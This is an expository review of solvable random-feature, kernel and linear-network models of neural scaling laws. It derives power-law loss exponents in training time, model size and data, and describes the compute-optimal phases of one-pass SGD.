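# Solvable random-feature and linear-network models of neural scaling laws

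## Power-law loss curves and the linear models that reproduce them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes these numbers step by step to bring the network's outputs closer to the right answers on a set of examples. The test loss is the average error on examples the network has not seen. Researchers have found that this loss follows a power law as networks grow and train for longer. Multiplying a resource, such as network size or training time, by a given factor reduces the part of the loss that can still shrink by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point. Such an empirical relation between test loss and parameters, data, training steps or compute is called a neural scaling law.

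A common way to write the law, and the one from which Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, set out, is

L(t, N) ≈ L_0 + a_t t^(-r_t) + a_N N^(-r_N)

Here N is the number of trainable parameters and t is the number of training steps. L_0 is the loss that remains however far N and t are scaled, and the other two terms are the reducible loss. The constants a_t and a_N and the exponents r_t and r_N are fitted to measured losses and vary with dataset and architecture. When N is very large, the last term becomes negligible and training time is the bottleneck. When t is very large, model size is the bottleneck. At a fixed batch size (the number of examples per step), compute is roughly C = Nt.

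*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) outlines the history of power-law loss curves. Joel Hestness and colleagues drew attention to them in 2017, though scattered examples go back to the late 1980s. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published an extensive study of language models, in which the exponents for model size and for data were both below 0.1. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues proposed the form with separate terms for model size and data, plus a floor, because even a perfect model cannot fully predict text. With an exponent of 0.1, halving the reducible loss takes about a thousand times as much data or as many parameters.

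A theory of this law has to explain why the loss follows a power law rather than decaying exponentially or dropping suddenly. It also has to derive the exponents from measurable properties of the data and the network, and it should determine how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and a longer training run. No such theory exists for the networks people use in practice. There is, however, a family of much simpler models, all versions of linear regression, that can be solved exactly and produce the same kind of curve.

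### Features, kernels and eigenmodes

A linear model turns an input x into a list of numbers, called features, and adds them up with adjustable weights. Training changes the weights but not the features. In a random-feature model, the features are generated at random, for example by setting a network's early layers at random and training only the last layer.

The kernel of such a model measures how similar two inputs are by multiplying their corresponding features and summing the products. When training corrects the model's output at one input, the output at another changes in proportion to the kernel between them.

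Features usually overlap, and some nearly duplicate others. A change of coordinates replaces them with new features, ψ_1, ψ_2, ψ_3, ..., that are uncorrelated over the data. These are the eigenmodes of the kernel. The eigenvalue λ_k is the average square of ψ_k over the data, and the modes are conventionally numbered from the largest eigenvalue down. For inputs spread evenly around a circle, with a kernel that depends only on the distance between two points, the eigenmodes are sine and cosine waves. If the kernel is smooth, low-frequency waves tend to have larger eigenvalues than high-frequency ones.

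The function the model has to learn, the target, is also a sum over these modes, y(x) = Σ c_k ψ_k(x), so mode k carries λ_k c_k² of the target's variance. Two power laws then describe the whole learning problem. In the notation of Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, they are

λ_k ~ k^(-α)

(target variance in all modes beyond k) ~ k^(-αβ)

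The capacity exponent α is the rate at which the eigenvalues decay, and it must be above 1 for their sum to be finite. The source exponent β measures how easy the target is for this kernel. The larger β is, the more of the target lies in the first few modes. For β below 1, the sum of the squared coefficients c_k² diverges, and Bordelon and colleagues class such tasks as hard in their later paper. They stress that real datasets mostly look hard in this sense, although textbook analyses of kernel methods often assume that this sum is finite.

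### Why a very wide network can behave like linear regression

A real network is not linear in its weights, so it is fair to ask what any of this has to do with one. The link is a first-order approximation. Write θ_0 for the weights at the start of training. For weights θ close to θ_0,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ_0) + ∇f(x; θ_0) · (θ - θ_0)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ_0) has one entry per weight, which measures how sensitive the output at x is to a small change in that weight. In the approximation, these sensitivities are the fixed features of a linear model, and the weight changes θ - θ_0 are its adjustable weights. The model's kernel is the neural tangent kernel (NTK).

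The approximation is only good if the weights stay near their starting values. In very wide networks, they do under one natural choice of scale for those values. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) explain in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a review of the field, that each weight hardly changes, but there are so many weights that the small changes add up to a large change in the output. In this lazy regime, the sensitivities keep their starting values because no weight moves far, so training the network on squared error is the same as linear regression with the sensitivities as features. The match is not perfect at finite width, but Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* that the variance around the linear model shrinks as one over the width.

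The scale of a network's output, as well as its width, affects whether it trains in the lazy regime. Simon and colleagues reproduce a 2019 experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues, in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate a network with three. The two runs differ only in a constant that multiplies the network's output. With a multiplier of 30, the loss fell while the weights barely moved. With a multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the three directions that the smaller network used. The second run shows feature learning, also called the rich regime, in which the features adapt to the data. Practical networks do a good deal of feature learning, and linear models often overestimate how many examples such networks need. The lazy regime is therefore an idealization, attractive mainly because it can be solved.

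An infinitely wide lazy network can use all the modes ψ_k, but a finite one has only N features, each a mixture of the modes that depends on the random initial weights. Bordelon and colleagues model each feature as a sum over all the modes, with independent random coefficients of mean zero and variance one. They acknowledge that they chose this model partly for convenience, since the form of the mixture in an actual network is generally unknown.

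### The loss under limited training time

Suppose first that features and data are both unlimited and only training time is short. The model is f(x) = Σ w_k ψ_k(x), and all the w_k start at zero. Because the modes are uncorrelated, the cross terms in the squared error average out, and the loss is a plain sum over modes:

L = Σ λ_k (c_k - w_k)²

Gradient descent moves each weight downhill at a rate proportional to the slope. With very small steps, and with constant factors absorbed into the unit of time, this gives

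dw_k/dt = λ_k (c_k - w_k)

Only quantities with the index k appear in this equation, so every mode learns on its own, as if the others did not exist. The gap c_k - w_k shrinks as exp(-λ_k t), and the loss is

L(t) = Σ λ_k c_k² exp(-2 λ_k t)

There is no power law in any single term. Each mode goes through an ordinary exponential decay, over a time of about 1/λ_k, which is k^α. Mode 1 is finished almost at once, and the later modes take longer and longer. By time t the model has learned roughly the modes for which k^α is smaller than t, that is, the first t^(1/α) of them. What remains is the target variance beyond that point, and inserting k = t^(1/α) into k^(-αβ) gives

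L(t) ~ t^(-β)

The power law comes from summing many exponential decays with widely spread time scales, and its exponent depends on how much of the target lies in the modes that are learned most slowly.

The sharp line between learned and unlearned modes is a simplification that affects the constant in front of the power law but not the exponent. If mode k carries a variance of k^(-αβ-1), replacing the sum over modes by an integral over k and substituting u = k^(-α) t gives Γ(β) / (α 2^β) times t^(-β) at large t, where Γ is the gamma function. Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024) derive the same expression in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* for the corresponding part of the loss when training uses random batches, with t replaced by the product of learning rate, batch size and number of steps.

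### The loss under limited model size

Now let training run forever on unlimited data, but with only N random features. A model with N weights can reach only an N-dimensional set of functions. Any part of the error that lies outside this set stays where it is, however long training goes on. The remaining question is which part of the target the N features capture. Every random feature contains every mode, but a mode with a large eigenvalue contributes far more variance to the mixture than one with a small eigenvalue. To a first approximation, then, N random features capture the first N modes and miss the rest, and the loss levels off at

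L(N) ~ N^(-αβ)

This counting argument fails for easier targets, and the papers disagree about where. Both of the Bordelon papers put the floor at N^(-α min(β, 2)), so that the simple formula would hold up to β = 2. The formula of Atanasov and colleagues, once translated into the same symbols, has min(β, 1) instead, and the capacity floor that Paquette and colleagues derive agrees with it. (Atanasov and Pehlevan are authors on all three of the other papers, which makes the discrepancy a little odd.)

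The smaller limit seems to be the right one. Each random feature mixes leading modes with some of the tail modes, which adds an error of about N^(-α) times the sum of the c_k² that the model has captured. When β < 1, this error is of the same order as the error from the missing tail, so it does not change the exponent. When β > 1, it is larger than the tail error, and the loss floor stays at N^(-α) however easy the target becomes. The formula N^(-αβ) therefore holds for hard tasks (β < 1), which seem to be the usual case in real data.

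### The loss under limited data: the early kernel results

The idea that a spectrum fixes a learning curve came before the models with a clock in them. In 2020 two groups derived power-law rates for kernel regression, meaning a model with unlimited features that trains to completion on P examples. One group was Stefano Spigler, Mario Geiger and Matthieu Wyart, and the other was Blake Bordelon, Abdulkadir Canatar and Cengiz Pehlevan. Bordelon and colleagues recover the kernel-regression curve as the limit of their own theory for infinite time and infinite width. For noiseless data and no added regularization, the share of mode k's variance that remains unlearned is, up to a common factor,

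(κ / (κ + P λ_k))²

where the number κ solves Σ P λ_k / (κ + P λ_k) = P.

The terms of that last sum are close to 1 for modes the model has learned and close to 0 for modes it has not. The condition therefore means that P examples are enough to learn about P modes. With λ_k ~ k^(-α), the boundary between learned and unlearned modes falls at an eigenvalue of about P^(-α), so the loss scales as P^(-αβ). In this case the formula does hold for β up to 2, because the square suppresses the errors in the leading modes more strongly than random features do.

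For hard tasks, the loss therefore scales with the same exponent in data and model size, but with a different exponent in training time. These early results could not show this difference because they covered only models at the end of training. In one-pass stochastic gradient descent (SGD), every batch is fresh, so the number of examples grows with the number of steps and data does not impose a separate limit.

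### A worked example

If α = 1.25 and β = 0.4, then αβ = 0.5, the task is hard, and the spectrum decays fairly slowly. The loss falls as t^(-0.4) with unlimited parameters and as N^(-0.5) with unlimited time.

With all the constants set to 1, the model has learned about 10,000^(0.8), or roughly 1,600, modes after 10,000 units of time, and the loss is about 0.025. To halve the loss, the model has to learn four times as many modes, because the tail shrinks only as 1/√k. The number of random features needs to grow only fourfold, but training time must grow by a factor of 4^(1.25), or about 5.7, because the additional modes take longer to learn.

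A model with 1,000 features has a loss floor of about 0.032. It gets near that floor after about 5,600 units of time, when mode 1,000 has had time to decay, and further training lowers the loss only slightly. Bordelon and colleagues simulated this case, and at long times the loss settled at a level proportional to N^(-0.5), as expected.

Adding the two limits gives L ≈ t^(-β) + N^(-αβ), up to constants, which has the shape of the empirical law with r_t = β, r_N = αβ and a floor of zero. Since α is above 1, the loss falls faster with model size than with time, so for hard tasks, training time should grow faster than model size as the compute budget increases. The sum leaves out terms that mix the effects of time, model size and batch noise, which can dominate the loss for easier tasks.

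### The same exponents under other names

The literature has no common notation, and α and β in particular mean different things in different papers. Paquette and colleagues use both for different quantities, which are marked in the table with primes that do not appear in the original.

| Quantity | α, β notation | Bordelon and colleagues, February 2024 | Paquette and colleagues | Atanasov and colleagues |
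|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue of mode k | k^(-α) | k^(-b) | k^(-2α') | k^(-α) |
| Target variance in mode k | k^(-αβ-1) | k^(-a) | k^(-2α'-2β') | k^(-1-2αr) |
| Target variance beyond mode k | k^(-αβ) | k^(-(a-1)) | k^(-(2α'+2β'-1)) | k^(-2αr) |
| Conversion | | b = α, a - 1 = αβ | 2α' = α, 2α' + 2β' - 1 = αβ | 2r = β |
| Number of parameters | N | N | d | N |
| The worked example | α = 1.25, β = 0.4 | a = 1.5, b = 1.25 | α' = 0.625, β' = 0.125 | α = 1.25, r = 0.2 |

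### Where the power-law spectrum comes from

The derivation assumes a power law in order to produce one, so much of the explanation has moved from the loss curve to the spectrum. But the spectrum can be measured without training a network. Bahri and colleagues computed the spectra of random-feature kernels on MNIST, a set of handwritten-digit images, and found that a power law describes them well. Bordelon and colleagues did the same for the NTK of an untrained image network, on the task of telling animate from inanimate objects, and found eigenvalues falling as k^(-2.0) and a leftover target variance falling as k^(-0.15). In the notation above, α is about 2 and β is only about 0.075, which means the task is very hard for that kernel.

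The kernel's smoothness may explain why the eigenvalues behave like this, since a smooth kernel cannot give much weight to fast oscillations. Bahri and colleagues use the classical bound that if a kernel on a d-dimensional space has s continuous derivatives, its eigenvalues fall at least as fast as n^(-(1+s/d)). In high dimensions there are many more independent waves below any given frequency, so the bound allows much slower decay. A power law follows if the eigenvalues of typical kernels decay no faster than the bound requires, which Bahri and colleagues assume. The argument concerns only α, so β must still be measured for a given target.

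The two numbers determine the loss curve of the lazy network, but the trained network may follow a different curve. Simon and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no existing framework can robustly predict the exponents of realistic systems from their data and architecture alone.

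## Fully trained random-feature models and the trade between data and parameters

Once training has converged, the loss depends only on the number of parameters N and the number of training examples P. Kernel regression is the special case in which N is infinite. When both are finite, either can limit the model's performance, and there is a trade-off between them.

### Four scaling regimes

Bahri and colleagues distinguish four regimes, according to which of N and P is larger and which of them is growing.

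As a small network of fixed size is trained on more data, its loss approaches a lower limit, the value it would reach with unlimited data. A training set of P examples estimates the true average loss with random errors of about 1/√P. In an average over many training sets, these errors cancel to first order and leave a term proportional to their square, so the gap between the loss and its limit shrinks as 1/P.

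In the opposite case, the dataset is small and fixed while the network grows, and the randomness comes from the features or the initial weights. The gap then shrinks as 1/N in a linear model. In a deep network it shrinks as one over the width, which is only 1/√N because the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width. Bahri and colleagues call both cases variance-limited. The exponent of 1, in P or in width, does not depend on the data or the architecture, since the only assumption is a smooth limit to expand around.

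Scaling is resolution-limited when the resource being increased is the scarce one. The exponent then depends on the data and in practice usually lies between 0 and 1.

| | More data | More parameters |
|---|---|---|
| N much larger than P | Resolution-limited: the loss falls with an exponent that depends on the data | Variance-limited: the gap to the limit falls as 1/N (linear model) or 1/width (deep network) |
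| P much larger than N | Variance-limited: the gap to the limit falls as 1/P | Resolution-limited: the loss falls with an exponent that depends on the data |

In the variance-limited regime, adding more of the abundant resource, whether data or parameters, only brings the loss closer to a plateau. The height of that plateau depends on the scarce resource, so lowering it requires more of that resource.

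### From the dimension of the data to the exponent

Natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel patterns. Suppose they lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface in that space, called a data manifold, and that the target varies smoothly along it. With P random training points on the manifold, the distance from a new point to its nearest neighbor is about P^(-1/d), so halving that distance takes 2^d times as many examples.

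If the model matches the target at every training point, and neither changes too steeply, the loss at a new point is at most proportional to its distance from the nearest training point. For P training points in d dimensions, Bahri and colleagues prove the resulting bound, P^(-1/d), but they expect the loss to fall faster. If the model is a good piecewise linear approximation to the target, its error scales as the square of the distance and its squared error as the fourth power, which gives P^(-4/d). The exponent 4/d drops from 1 at d = 4 to 0.1 at d = 40. The same reasoning applies to parameters if a model with N parameters can match the target at about N points.

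Analyzing the spectrum of a linear model gives a similar result. In the model Bahri and colleagues use, a "teacher" generates answers by summing many features, weighted by independent random coefficients of equal variance. A "student" receives N combinations of those features and fits P of the teacher's answers by least squares. With unlimited data, the student's loss is the part of the teacher's variance outside the span of the student's features. With unlimited features, the loss is the part of that variance that the P training points leave undetermined.

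The random coefficients fix how hard the task is. If every c_k² has the same average, mode k carries variance in proportion to λ_k, and the variance beyond mode k falls as k^(-(α-1)). In other words, αβ = α - 1, so β = 1 - 1/α and the task is always hard. Both resolution-limited curves then have the same exponent:

L(N) ~ N^(-(α-1)), L(P) ~ P^(-(α-1))

If a kernel has s continuous derivatives and its eigenvalues decay as slowly as that smoothness allows, then α - 1 = s/d. This exponent is again inversely proportional to the dimension of the data, but with s in the numerator instead of 4.

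### What the image experiments confirmed

Bahri and colleagues built random features from untrained networks and applied them to MNIST digits at several image resolutions. They observed all four regimes. The variance-limited exponents stayed at 1 across image resolutions, and the resolution-limited exponents for data and for parameters both followed the measured value of α - 1.

They then tested trained deep networks. With a random teacher network and inputs of dimension d between 2 and 9, the exponents were close to 4/d. On real image sets, the variance-limited exponents were again close to 1 for several architectures and loss functions, though in deliberately extreme conditions. One set of tests used networks with about 1,000 parameters and far more training examples than parameters. The other used 100 training images and networks up to 11,585 neurons wide.

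The link to dimension is less convincing on real images. Bahri and colleagues compared the exponents of two kinds of convolutional network with estimates of d for each image set, and found no clear agreement with 4/d. They got clearer results by altering the datasets. Merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, into broader groups changed the loss but not the exponent. Adding noise to the photographs in CIFAR-10, a similar set, changed the exponent a great deal. They take this as a sign that deep networks mostly learn the structure of the images, whatever the labels.

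With fixed features, however, the exponent also depends on the labels, so the spectrum alone is a poor guide to the exponent for a real target. On CIFAR-10, untrained kernels had clearly larger exponents on random teacher targets than on the real labels. The real labels had evenly spread coefficients only for one well-performing kernel and for the features of a trained network. In the animate-versus-inanimate task that Bordelon and colleagues measured, α is about 2, so the random-teacher assumption would imply a loss exponent of about 1, but the measured tail of the target implies 0.15.

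### A model with a finite latent space

*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) adds a third scale to the problem. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the covariance matrix of the raw pixels has only 3,072 eigenvalues. They follow a power law from about the tenth onward and then break off. A linear map to a larger set of features cannot extend the power law, because the extra eigenvalues are all zero. Random features with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can extend it up to the smaller of N and P.

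Nonlinear features are awkward to analyze, so Maloney and colleagues compress a very large set of latent features for each data point instead of expanding a small input into many features. The latent features are M independent Gaussian coordinates with variances λ_k ~ k^(-α). (They write this exponent as 1 + α, so their α is α - 1 here.) The target is a random combination of all M coordinates. The model receives N random combinations of them and fits a linear function to P examples by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty γ on large weights.

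With no noise in the labels and γ close to zero, the average loss is, up to a constant factor,

L(N, P) = κ(N) / (1 - N/P) for N < P

L(N, P) = κ(P) / (1 - P/N) for P < N

where κ(n) solves Σ λ_k / (κ + n λ_k) = 1. This is the condition that fixed κ in kernel regression, with n in place of P. It holds for N and P below M and for any spectrum. The number κ(n) measures how much of the latent variance n features, or n examples, fail to capture. As in kernel regression, the boundary between captured and missed modes falls near k = n, so κ(n) is about n λ_n, which scales as n^(-(α-1)).

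Swapping N and P leaves the loss unchanged. The model trains on an N × P matrix of feature values, with a row for each feature and a column for each example. This matrix is the product of an N × M matrix of random weights and an M × P matrix of random data. The rows of the weight matrix and the columns of the data matrix are random vectors in the same latent space, so transposing the feature matrix exchanges their roles. *Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory* (Zhang, 2024) shows that this symmetry holds for every value of γ. Label noise breaks it, because the noise belongs to the examples and has no counterpart among the features.

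The same formula shows why data without a power-law spectrum give no scaling law. If all M coordinates have variance 1, the condition becomes M / (κ + n) = 1, so κ(n) = M - n. With unlimited features, the loss is then proportional to 1 - P/M, a straight line that reaches zero at P = M. If M is a million, the first 1,000 examples remove a tenth of a percent of the loss. Every direction matters equally, so each example removes the same amount of loss, whereas under a power law early examples remove more than later ones.

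### Why data and parameters should grow together

At N = P, both denominators vanish and the loss diverges. The model has just enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, and it overfits badly even when the labels contain no noise, because the random features are themselves a noisy sample of the latent ones. On either side of this peak the loss falls again, a pattern called double descent. A suitable ridge penalty removes the peak. In simulations with the best γ for each N and P, Maloney and colleagues found that a simple formula fits the loss well as long as M is much larger than both:

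L(N, P) ≈ L_0 (1/N + 1/P)^(α-1)

When N = P, doubling both halves the sum in brackets. Adding unlimited data while keeping N fixed also halves it, so according to this formula an infinite dataset reduces the sum no more than doubling both the data and the parameters does. Each new example provides information about roughly one more mode, and representing that mode takes roughly one more feature. For a fixed product NP, the sum is smallest when N and P are equal.

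Maloney and colleagues note that this result agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues, who found that language models and their datasets should grow in proportion, and disagrees somewhat with the earlier results of Kaplan and colleagues. The agreement is suggestive at best, because the model describes linear regression at the end of training and ignores the compute used to get there.

The simple formula was a fit, but Zhang derives a solution for general γ. This solution multiplies the simple formula by a factor that depends on α and the ratio N/P. The factor equals 1 when α = 2 and approaches 1 when N and P are very different. At N = P, the approximate solution gives a loss about 9 percent above the simple formula if α - 1 is 0.5, and about 28 percent below it if α - 1 is 2. Growing N and P in proportion keeps the factor constant, so the exponent doesn't change.

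Zhang also finds that too large a penalty always hurts, while too small a penalty does little harm unless N and P are close. The best γ scales roughly as (1/N + 1/P)^(α-2), so for α below 2 it should increase as the model and the dataset grow. If practical networks followed a similar rule, the penalty would need less retuning at each size.

### Where the power law ends

So far M has been larger than everything else. With unlimited features and noiseless labels, the loss follows the power law while P is far below M, then drops steeply and reaches zero at P = M, where the examples determine all M coordinates of the target. If P exceeds M but N does not, the model has too few features to represent the whole target, and its loss plateaus.

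With label noise, once N and P both exceed M, the remaining loss falls as 1/P, the usual rate for estimating a fixed number of unknowns. This is slower than before if the task's earlier exponent was above 1, and faster if it was below 1. Maloney and colleagues are unsure whether this carries over to language models, because the noise in their model is independent from one example to the next, which may not describe text well.

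Before the end is in sight, the finite latent space lowers the loss to about

L_0 [(1/N + 1/P)^(α-1) - M^(-(α-1))]

This formula fits simulations better than the pure power law as N approaches M. Because the pure law had worked well for language models, Maloney and colleagues infer that a finite M had not yet affected them, and they suggest estimating M from future measurements. That may be difficult because the correction is a constant, which a fit with an adjustable floor could absorb. The curve would look like an ordinary power law until N or P came close to M, so forecasters would have little warning of the change.

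M also differs from the manifold dimension d. Maloney and colleagues simulated latent data and measured how quickly the distance between nearest neighbors shrinks as points are added. The rate depended on α and not on M. A dataset can therefore have a low dimension, as Bahri and colleagues define it, and still have an enormous number of latent features, most with very little variance.

### Whether nonlinear features keep the data's exponent

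Compressing a large latent space is a stand-in for what nonlinear features do to a small input. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, analyze the nonlinear case directly. Their inputs are Gaussian vectors with v coordinates and eigenvalues λ_k ~ k^(-α), with α above 1. Each of N features takes a random combination of the coordinates and applies a polynomial of degree p. With high probability for large N, the eigenvalues up to about k = N / log^(p+1)(N) follow, within constant factors,

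λ_k ~ (log^(p-1)(k+1) / k)^α

The remaining eigenvalues, whose share of the total grows with N, satisfy looser bounds with the same α. The exponent is unchanged, up to logarithmic factors.

The logarithm comes from counting the products of p coordinates in a polynomial of degree p. The product of coordinates k_1, ..., k_p has a variance of about (k_1 k_2 ... k_p)^(-α), and the number of combinations for which k_1 k_2 ... k_p is at most X grows as X log^(p-1) X, slightly faster than X. Sorting the products by variance therefore gives almost the original power law. There are about v^p products, so the power law can continue well beyond v. For p of 2 or more, the theorem allows N to grow almost as fast as v^p, which supports the idea that nonlinearity creates useful features beyond the input dimension.

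The proof does not cover ReLU, but in numerical experiments the leading eigenvalues for ReLU decay at the same rate. Replacing Gaussian inputs with CIFAR-10 images also barely changes the decay.

At practical sizes, though, the logarithm still matters. For α = 1.31 and polynomials of degree 2 or 3, a straight-line fit to modes 11 to 200 gives an apparent exponent between 1.06 and 1.17. In the model of Maloney and colleagues, the loss exponent is α - 1, so if those modes governed the loss, that exponent would fall from 0.31 to between 0.06 and 0.17. Training also changes the spectrum. For CIFAR-10, the pixel exponent is 1.35, while the last layers of three trained networks have exponents between 1.40 and 1.53. A spectrum measured on raw data therefore can't accurately predict the loss exponent of a deep network.

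### Reading the regimes off a pair of exponents

Suppose a fit to the loss of a large chemistry model gives an exponent of about 1 for parameters and 0.54 for data. The model could then belong in the top row of the table above, with variance-limited scaling in size and resolution-limited scaling in data. On that reading, the exponent of 1 would be universal, and 0.54 would be a property of the molecules, whose manifold would have about seven dimensions by the 4/d rule.

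One weakness of this reading is that the variance-limited exponent is 1 in the number of parameters only for linear models. For a deep network that grows in width, it is 1 in the width and about 0.5 in the number of parameters. The variance-limited regime also requires more parameters than examples, and it describes the gap to a plateau at a fixed dataset size. If the model has far fewer parameters than examples, its size scaling is resolution-limited, and an exponent of 1 is a coincidence. The numbers also would not fit the model of Maloney and colleagues, in which the two resolution-limited exponents are equal. A better test would be to widen the network on a small, fixed dataset and subtract its infinite-width loss from the loss at each width. If the scaling is variance-limited, the difference should halve each time the width doubles.

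## Random features under one-pass SGD and the phases of compute-optimal training

The formulas for fully trained models leave out the compute used in training. With a fixed amount of compute, C = Nt, a larger model gets fewer training steps, so the best model size depends on how the loss falls during training. Paquette and colleagues solve this problem for random features trained by one-pass SGD. In one of their examples, with a budget of 10 million operations, the best size is about 6,400 parameters. A model with 1,600 parameters soon levels off at a high loss, while one with 51,200 could reach a much lower loss but runs out of compute long before it does.

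As before, the inputs are Gaussian with eigenvalues λ_k ~ k^(-α), the features are N random combinations of the inputs, and the labels have no noise. The learning rate γ is constant. At fixed compute, a larger batch means proportionally fewer steps, so the batch size does not affect the exponents. The formulas below therefore use one example per step.

### How batch noise enters the loss

With exact gradients, the model learns each eigenmode independently, but random batches couple the modes. Each SGD step is proportional to the model's error on one example times that example's features. An error from a mode the model has not yet learned therefore also moves the weights of all the other modes, including those that were already correct. These movements have zero mean but nonzero variance.

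Let μ_j be the eigenvalues of the N random features, and let e_j² be the average squared distance between the weight on eigenmode j and its best value. One step changes e_j² by

-2γ μ_j e_j² + 2γ² μ_j² e_j² + γ² μ_j L(t)

Here -2γ μ_j e_j² is the progress that gradient descent would make, γ² μ_j L(t) is the noise, and the middle term is a small correction. The noise is proportional to the total loss, so it dies away as the model's errors do. Solving this equation for every mode and adding up the results gives

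L(t) = F(t) + Σ K(t-1-s) L(s), summed over all earlier steps s

An equation of this type, in which an unknown function depends on its own past values, is a Volterra equation. F(t) is the loss that gradient descent would reach without noise. K(s) measures how much extra loss remains s steps after a unit of loss has disturbed the weights:

K(s) = γ² Σ μ_j² (1 - 2γ μ_j + 2γ² μ_j²)^s

The sum of K over all s must be below 1. Otherwise each unit of loss eventually produces at least one more, and training does not settle. For small learning rates, this sum is about (γ/2) Σ μ_j. When α is above 1, the eigenvalues have a finite sum, so the same learning rate is safe at every model size.

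Repeatedly substituting the equation into itself gives the loss as the sum of F, the noise that F causes, the noise caused by that noise, and so on. Paquette and colleagues prove that, for learning rates up to half the stability limit, this sum is within constant factors of F(t) + K(t)/γ. For targets with β above 1, K(t)/γ is mostly noise left over from the first few steps, when the errors were largest.

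The Volterra equation describes the average over random batches. For α above 1, individual runs still vary around that average, even in very large models.

### Removing the randomness of the features

F and K still depend on the particular draw of random features. Paquette and colleagues remove this dependence with a deterministic equivalent, a tool from random matrix theory. It replaces a large random matrix with a fixed one that gives nearly the same results.

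The object they replace is the resolvent, (A - z)^(-1), where A is the covariance matrix of the random features expressed in the original coordinates and z is a complex number. The resolvent contains everything that F and K need, since integrating it around a loop that encloses the eigenvalues of A recovers any smooth function of A. Its replacement is a diagonal matrix with the entries 1/(λ_k m(z) - z), where m(z) solves

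m(z) = 1 / (1 + (1/N) Σ λ_k / (λ_k m(z) - z))

If m(z) were 1, this would be the resolvent of the original spectrum. The random features therefore act as if they multiplied every eigenvalue by m(z), which is close to 1 when z is on the scale of the large eigenvalues and goes to zero near z = 0.

Close to z = 0, the equation reduces to one that has already appeared. The ratio -z/m(z) approaches κ(N)/N, where κ(N) is the number that fixed the loss in the model of Maloney and colleagues. The loss that remains after unlimited training is then approximately

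Σ λ_k c_k² κ / (κ + N λ_k)

Each mode keeps a share κ / (κ + N λ_k) of its variance, whereas in kernel regression this kind of factor is squared. For a leading mode, this leaves an error of about c_k² κ/N, which scales as N^(-α) and explains the limit on the floor for easier targets.

All the theorems about phases concern the deterministic equivalent. Paquette and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the ratio between its loss and the true average loss of SGD approaches 1 as models grow. Their simulations support this, since the loss curves computed from the deterministic equivalent lie on top of the measured ones for models of 200 to 12,800 parameters.

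### The four terms of the loss

For α above 1, the loss is a sum of four power laws, up to constant factors. Three of them decay with training time. Each of these three comes from a sum over modes of the same form as the one that gave L(t) ~ t^(-β) for a model with unlimited features, and they differ only in how the initial error is spread over the modes.

| Term | Size | Initial error in mode k | Cause |
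|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned features | t^(-β) | k^(-αβ-1) | Parts of the target that training has not yet reached |
| Distorted features | N^(-1) t^(-(1-1/α)), for β above 1 | k^(-α) / N | Random mixing spreads some of the leading modes over many slow ones |
| SGD noise | t^(-(2-1/α)) | k^(-2α) | Random batches disturb weights that were already right |
| Capacity floor | N^(-α min(β, 1)) | Does not decay | N features cannot represent the whole target |

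The aligned features are the eigenmodes of the random features that closely resemble eigenmodes of the original kernel. They contribute the loss curve the model would have if its features were not random.

The match is imperfect because the random mixing scatters a small part of each leading mode over many later ones, which train slowly. The scattered part has roughly equal coefficients in these later modes, with squares of about (1/N) Σ c_k². A target with equal coefficients is the random teacher that Bahri and colleagues studied, for which β = 1 - 1/α. Inserting this value into t^(-β) gives the time exponent of the distorted-features term, and the factor 1/N comes from the size of the scattered part. The model can still learn this part, and by t = N^α the term has shrunk to N^(-α), the level of the floor.

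The same argument gives the exponent of the SGD noise. A disturbance adds an error proportional to λ_k² to mode k, so the total error in modes beyond k falls as k^(-(2α-1)). A target with that tail would have β = 2 - 1/α. The unlearned part of the target decays more slowly than the noise if β is below this value, and faster if β is above it.

Bordelon and colleagues use a method from statistical physics and get the same four terms, apart from the disagreement over the floor described earlier. Their noise term also includes a factor of the learning rate divided by the batch size.

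### Balancing the terms at fixed compute

For any fixed C, a larger model reduces some terms in the loss and increases others. The loss equals its largest term to within a constant factor, so the best model size is where two terms are equal. β determines which two, and this dependence defines the phases. For α above 1 there are three phases, which coincide with the hard, easy and super-easy tasks of Bordelon and colleagues.

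| | Phase I (Ia) | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Hard: β below 1 | Easy: β between 1 and 2 - 1/α | Super-easy: β above 2 - 1/α |
| Terms that balance | Aligned features and capacity floor | Aligned and distorted features | SGD noise and distorted features |
| Best model size N | C^(1/(1+α)) | C^((αβ-α+1)/(αβ+1)) | C^(1/2) |
| Best training time t | C^(α/(1+α)) | C^(α/(αβ+1)) | C^(1/2) |
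| Lowest loss | C^(-αβ/(1+α)) | C^(-αβ/(αβ+1)) | C^(-(1-1/(2α))) |

In Phase I, the distorted-features term is absent and the SGD noise is too small to matter. The best strategy is to train until the loss reaches the floor, at t ~ N^α, and then use any further compute for a larger model. In the earlier example, with α = 1.25 and β = 0.4, the best use of ten times as much compute is to train a model about 2.8 times as large for about 3.6 times as long, which lowers the loss by 40 percent. Halving the loss takes about 23 times as much compute.

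Phase II is less intuitive, because there the best strategy is to stop well before the floor. At the point where the aligned and distorted terms are equal,

t^(-β) = N^(-1) t^(-(1-1/α))

Solving for the model size gives N = t^(β-1+1/α). The compute is then C = Nt = t^(β+1/α), so t = C^(α/(αβ+1)). Putting this into t^(-β) gives a loss of C^(-αβ/(αβ+1)), and dividing C by t gives the model size in the table.

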